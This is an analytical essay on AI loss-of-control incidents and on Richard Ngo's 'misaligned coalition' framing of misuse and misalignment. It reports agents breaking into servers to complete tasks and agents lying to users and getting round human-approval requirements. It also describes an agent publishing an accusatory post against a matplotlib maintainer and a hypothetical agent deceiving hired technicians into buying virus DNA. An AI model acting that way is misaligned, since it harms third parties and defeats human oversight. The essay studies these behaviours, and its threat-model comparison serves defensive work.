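Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold, from 65 to 319, which is more informative than the total. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7 over the same period, so general interest in the subject doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. The rise could reflect worse behaviour, more people using agents, or better evidence in the posts, and the data can't separate these explanations.

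The count has kept growing. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 for the year so far. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed their agents' break-ins in July, which may have made people more likely to report smaller incidents. According to Eastern Eye, the incidents range from minor rule-breaking to systems that lie to users and find ways around requirements for human approval. The method that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe collects posts only from X, so if the Observatory still uses it, the count probably misses much of what happens in hospitals, banks and ministries. Adding up different databases wouldn't solve this, because they can draw on each other. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for example, is an entry in another incident monitor about the Observatory's July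 count.

### Ngo's misaligned coalition

The Observatory's highest-scoring incident shows how hard it can be to tell who was in charge. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for an attack. This suggests that the agent initiated it, but the owner supplied the evidence, and instructions can encourage aggression without explicitly asking for it.

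In a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment because it often doesn't matter. He argued that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them by telling them to do something autonomously, and that such misuse will look much the same as misalignment except for the first step.

His technical argument is that work on either problem helps with the other. Monitoring an AI system's behaviour takes much the same equipment as monitoring its users. Finding a model that is waiting for a chance to pursue its own aims is like finding one in which an attacker has planted a backdoor, because in both cases a rare input changes the model's behaviour completely. Secret messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, which are prompts used to get round a model's refusals, because both are inputs that make a model do something bad.

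He argues that, for governance, the actor's scale and position matter more. Terrorists with an openly available model might build a biological weapon, which is a reason to restrict such models. But states have built most of the worst biological weapons and will have advanced AI anyway, so someone worried about states might want open models to help with defence. The threat from misalignment varies just as much, since a misaligned system on a lone server in the Bahamas is very different from one that a major military uses widely.

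Ngo would therefore have analysts look for a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. Either people or AI systems might lead it, and it may not be clear which. He sees small coalitions as a danger if AI is widely available, and large ones as a danger if a few organisations control it. He hopes that using one framework for both will keep AI safety from splitting along party lines.

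The technical argument has good support. *AI-enabled coups*, which is about small groups using AI to seize power, finds that its threat models apply almost directly to a takeover by AI. For example, an audit for secret loyalty to an executive could also uncover an aim that nobody intended. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, agrees that many of the same tools work against both tampering by an adversary and misalignment. But it adds that misalignment can emerge from training without any adversary, and may get worse as systems become more capable.

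The governance argument is less convincing. It shows that misuse by terrorists differs from misuse by states, but not that misuse is the same as misalignment. Even if misuse varies by actor, we still need to know whether misuse or misalignment caused a given harm.

### When it matters who is in charge

Ngo is right in a case where three people and an AI agent are trying to buy the DNA for a dangerous virus. A supplier that screens its orders should refuse the order whether the people are extremists using the agent as an assistant or technicians whom the agent hired by pretending the work was vaccine research. The supplier doesn't need to know who leads the group, and waiting to find out would be reckless.

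The police who find the group do need to know whether the people or the agent is in charge, because the best response in one case largely fails in the other. If the people are in charge, arresting them probably ends the plot, whereas switching off the agent leaves three extremists who can get another one. If the agent is in charge, arresting the technicians leaves it free to hire replacements, whereas switching off every copy of it leaves only three people who thought they were making a vaccine.

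The same distinction applies to the matplotlib dispute on a smaller scale. The maintainers can block the agent's account without knowing who wanted the blog post, but the company that supplies the model needs to know. Banning the owner solves the problem if he ordered the post. If he didn't, other owners' agents may do the same thing until somebody changes the model or its instructions. Ngo claims only that we can ignore the question most of the time, which allows for such exceptions. His claim holds better for stopping an attack in progress than for preventing the next one.

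His definition also leaves out much AI-initiated harm. The booking agent was trying to get two cinema seats, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. Neither was trying to grab power in any ordinary sense. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) had already questioned the usual categories with another scenario that needn't involve a power grab, in which AI gives people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources that they don't care about or own.

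### What each description is good for

| Description | What it helps predict | What it helps measure | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | What an agent could damage with the access it has | How much of its activity people review, and how it behaves under staged pressure | Abuse of access, through narrow permissions, second approvals and a channel for raising problems |
| Diamond Model profile | What an escaped agent would need next, such as computing power or money | Visible traces, such as network traffic and payments | Later stages of an attack, by cutting off the agent's infrastructure |
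| Misaligned coalition | What people and AI systems could do by combining their strengths | Little so far, since Ngo offers no scale or data | Attacks that the same defence blocks whoever leads them |

The insider model is the most useful of the three for an organisation that runs agents, because it leads directly to measures the organisation can take beforehand, and researchers have tested at least one of them. The Diamond Model is more useful to outside investigators, who have to start from traces. Ngo's coalition is mainly a reason to build defences that work against both people and AI systems.

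None of these descriptions predicts whether an agent with an innocent task will choose a harmful way to do it. The insider model would have given the booking company a reason to limit what its agent could do to other people's servers, and the Diamond Model could have helped the cinema trace the break-in to that company. The company would still have to test the agent's propensity, meaning how often it would break in if it could.
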